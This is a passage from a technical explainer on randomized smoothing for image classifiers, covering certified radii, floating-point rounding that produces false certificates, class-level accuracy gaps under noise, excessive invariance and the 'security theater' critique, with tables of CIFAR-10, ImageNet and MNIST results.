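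The table compares mean certified radii for unaltered and altered images.

| Dataset | σ | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the altered images had larger radii on average for all their models, but their figures for ImageNet at σ = 0.5 and 1.0 show the opposite. They tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong classes on ImageNet, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

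Rejecting images with small radii to catch attacks would tend to remove genuine images first on CIFAR-10. It might help somewhat on ImageNet at the higher noise levels, though the radii of genuine and attacked images overlap a good deal there. Cullen and colleagues accept that attacked inputs may often get smaller certificates, since they tend to lie near a decision boundary, but stress that no theory supports this as a rule. In their view, the only reliable signal is a missing certificate.

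*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) reports that attackers can use certified radii to find smaller successful changes to an input. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend showing the radii only to trusted users. This helps only against attackers who don't have a copy of the model, because anyone with a copy can compute the radii themselves.

### When rounding breaks the proof

The smoothing theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. Voráček and Hein show that this difference can produce false certificates.

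The proof relies on the overlap between the noisy copies of two nearby inputs. Rounding can destroy this overlap, because the rounded sum of an input and noise contains traces of the input.

Arithmetic with three significant digits shows how. Adding the noise value −0.808 to the input 0.820 gives 0.012. No three-digit noise value turns 0.820 into 0.0123, because that would take −0.8077, which has four digits. But 0.0123 is a possible noisy copy of the input 0. A classifier can detect the difference by subtracting 0.820 from a noisy value, adding it back, and checking whether the value has changed. 0.012 comes back unchanged, but 0.0123 becomes −0.808 after rounding and then 0.012, losing its last digit.

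Voráček and Hein built this test into a classifier that takes a single ordinary floating-point number. It returns 1 if the subtraction and addition leave the number unchanged, and 0 otherwise. With σ = 0.5, it returned 1 for all 100,000 noisy copies of 210/255, or about 0.82. The usual calculation therefore gives a certified radius of 1.9, and even a cruder statistical bound gives 1.26. The input 0 is within both radii, at a distance of 0.82, but the classifier returned 1 for only 46% of its noisy copies, so the smoothed classifier returns 0 there.

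The problem is worse for images because each pixel can reveal a little information. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, Voráček and Hein could find a second image that differed by at most 2 grey levels per value, where each noisy value from the first image had at most a 99% chance of being possible for the second. Across half of the 3,072 values, the chance that all of them are possible for the second image is about two in ten million. Noisy copies of two nearly identical images can therefore be told apart almost every time.

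Voráček and Hein used this to construct a classifier for a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3 on 1,000 test images, even though every one of those images had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company that knew the test images could combine such a classifier with an ordinary network to pass an audit. They compare this to the diesel scandal, in which cars detected the emissions test and changed their behaviour.

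Their repair starts by rounding every noisy value to a whole grey level before the network receives it. The rounding counts as part of the base classifier, so the theorem still applies. Adding noise and then rounding would still depend on the computer's imperfect Gaussian sampler, so the repaired method draws the rounded value directly.

For each grey level, the developer computes in advance, to very high precision, the probability that a noisy value would round to it. At σ = 0.5, for example, a value of 100 has about a 0.3% chance of staying at 100. Random 64-bit integers then select grey levels with these probabilities. The only remaining assumption is that the random bits behave like fair coin tosses. Among 100,000 noisy copies of an ImageNet picture, the chance that any value deviates from the exact distribution is below four in a million.

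With the repair, the one-input example gets a radius of 0.6, which is consistent with the distance of 0.82 because it is smaller. On CIFAR-10, the repaired and ordinary methods gave almost the same certified accuracy for a standard network, differing by at most 0.4 percentage points on 500 images. With reused noise, the repaired method took 9.87 seconds per image, compared with 9.82 for the ordinary method. Drawing fresh noise for every image raised this to 31.7 seconds. On ImageNet, fresh noise raised the time per image from under 9 seconds to 129.

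Rounding has therefore probably not distorted published results for ordinary networks, though Voráček and Hein tested only a few. The repair matters most to an auditor who receives a model from someone with a reason to cheat. Rounding is less of a problem for other kinds of certificate. Voráček and Hein expect rounding errors in Lipschitz networks to stay tiny because each layer is built not to magnify them, and developers of bound-propagation methods can include rounding in their bounds.

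### Classes that lose ground under noise

Smoothing can make a classifier's answers more stable by causing it never to predict one of the classes, as happened to class B in the earlier example with a single number.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues studied this effect in general in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020). Suppose a class occupies a ball of radius r in a d-dimensional input space. Once the typical length of the noise, σ√d, exceeds r, more than half the noisy copies fall outside the ball, even for the image at its centre, so in a two-class problem the smoothed classifier never predicts that class. With d = 50 and r = 1, this happens at σ = 0.141. Regions that extend to infinity in some directions don't vanish, but they shrink if they are narrow enough. A region with a single flat boundary keeps its size.

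Mohapatra and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with Gaussian augmentation and measured the accuracy of each class. The last two columns give the mean certified radius, first for correctly classified images only and then for all images, counting the radius of misclassified images as zero.

| σ | Worst class | Best class | Radius, correct images | Radius, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 67.8% | 93.4% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
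| 0.25 | 55.4% | 89.2% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 42.4% | 81.9% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 20.8% | 72.8% | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| 3.00 | 1.2% | 41.0% | 1.80 | 0.32 |

The gap between the best and worst classes doubled from 26 points at σ = 0.12 to 52 at σ = 1.00. A comparable network without smoothing had a gap of 18 points. Accuracy on cats was low at both noise levels. In the example Mohapatra and colleagues highlight, the network recognised 67% of cats at σ = 0.12. At σ = 1.00, it recognised 22% of cats and 68% of ships.

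In the radius columns, the mean over correctly classified images can mislead. It rises steadily with σ to 1.80, but at that point the network almost never recognises its worst class. When errors count as zero, the mean peaks at around σ = 0.5 to 1.0.

Training on noise helps, because it pushes the boundaries of compact classes outwards. Without it, accuracy at σ = 0.12 ranged from 0% for the worst CIFAR-10 class to 100% for the best. But noise training doesn't solve the problem. At σ = 1.00, using ten noisy copies of each training image instead of one raised the worst class's accuracy from 22% to 28%, but using fifty lowered it to 3%.

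The experiments show the gap more clearly than they show its cause. Noise also hides fine detail, and telling a cat from a dog probably takes more detail than recognising a ship, so a gap could appear whatever the shape of the decision regions. The harm to users is the same either way. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls the gap a serious fairness issue that developers must address before they can fully use the method in practice. Developers can at least report certified accuracy for each class, which needs no extra runs of the network on images already certified.

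### When the radius is too large

A large certified radius can force the classifier to be wrong. Suppose an attacker can turn a picture of a 3 into a picture of a 5 with a change of size 2. A classifier that labels the original correctly and is constant within a radius of 2.5 around it must also call the altered picture a 3. The certificate is valid even though the second label is wrong.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues call such classifiers excessively invariant. They tested an MNIST network with a proven accuracy of 87% under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.4. This is a large budget for pixel values between 0 and 1, since an attacker can lighten the black background to 0.4 and darken a white stroke to 0.6. The argument applies to any certificate that a prediction stays constant, including those from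 randomized smoothing, although this network's proof came from a different method.

Tramèr's team altered digits within this budget to change which digit people would see, one set with an algorithm and another by hand. They asked 40 people to label digits from the study.

| | Algorithm, 100 images | By hand, 50 images |
|---|---|---|
| People agreed on a new digit | 37% | 88% |
| Network agreed with people | 63% | 12% |

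The network matched the original test labels on 96% of the algorithm's images, as expected from a proof that its predictions stay constant. Its errors were mostly on images where people now saw a different digit. The proof of 87% accuracy is mathematically correct, but it assumes that the true label never changes within the perturbation budget, and for many images it did change.

Shrinking the radius does not solve this problem, because no single radius suits every image. Tramèr and colleagues show that two changes of the same ℓ2 length can affect an image's meaning very differently. In one ImageNet picture, a change of length 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same length was barely visible. A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one is as hard to find as a perfect classifier, because it would always place images of the same class closer to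 each other than to images of other classes. One could then label any image correctly by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

Randomized smoothing on ImageNet is mostly far from this limit, since its radii rarely exceed 3. Small objects are an exception. If a picture's label depends on an object that covers 3 × 3 pixels, painting over it changes 27 colour values, and if each changes by 0.5, the total ℓ2 change is only 2.6. On CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues warn that some defences already aim at an ℓ∞ budget of 32/255, although changes of that size can make an image of one class resemble another.

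They also found that even MNIST networks trained against budgets below 0.1 agreed with people on the altered digits less often than an undefended network did. Rotating and shifting the training images reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

### The charge of "security theater"

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. Developers present them as guarantees against adversarial examples, and a customer who hears "guarantee" may decide that no other protection is needed. An attacker can then rotate the image, make a large but inconspicuous change, or tamper with the training data, none of which an ℓ2 certificate covers.

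Even a limited guarantee rules out every successful attack within its limits. An adversarially trained network may withstand AutoAttack today and fail against a stronger attack next year, but with a valid certificate, no future attack can change the smoothed classifier's answer by moving the image less than R. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this advantage and accept that partial protection is better than none. They also consider the reply that certificates are still a research tool for specialists, who know the limits, but they worry that the limits will get lost when specialists pass the results on to others.

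The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how people will use it. The charge depends on a prediction that users will misread certificates and neglect other defences. Cullen and colleagues support this prediction by analogy with privacy guarantees, which companies can use as advertising, but offer no observations of people who rely on certified models. Although the prediction is plausible, it is a reason to describe certificates accurately rather than to abandon them.

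How much security a certificate adds depends mainly on whether small ℓ2 changes are the attacker's best option. The certificate may rule out most of the remaining attacks if the system's other checks already reject large changes, for instance by comparing each image with a trusted original, but it adds very little security if attackers can submit any picture they like.

### Checking one published claim

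The table applies the points above to the 49% certified accuracy that Cohen and colleagues reported for ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5.

| What to check | The ImageNet result |
|---|---|
| Classifier | a ResNet-50 smoothed with σ = 0.25, not the ResNet-50 on its own |
| Images counted | those with a correct answer and a radius of at least 0.5 |
| Images not counted | 18% correct but with too small a radius; 33% wrong or unanswered |
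| Covered changes | one colour value by up to 127 grey levels, or all 150,528 values by a third of a grey level each |
| False certificates | at most 0.1% per image, so on average no more than one in every two tests of 500 images |
| Test sample | 500 images, which gives a sampling error of about 2 points |
| Arithmetic | ordinary floating-point noise, without the later repair |
| Weakest classes | unknown; 500 images can't cover 1,000 classes |
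| True label within the radius | almost always unchanged, except perhaps where it depends on a tiny object |
| Time | 110 seconds per certificate |

None of these points refutes the claim. Sampling error is the largest source of uncertainty in the figure itself, and the accuracy on all ImageNet validation images could plausibly be from 45% to 53%. Correcting for possible false certificates would lower the figure by only about one percentage point.

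The 49% is an average over test pictures, not the chance that a particular answer is safe. To check one answer, an operator has to certify that picture, which takes nearly two minutes and can show only that the answer is stable. The average also applies only if pictures arrive at random, and an attacker who can choose which picture to alter will start with one of the other 51%.
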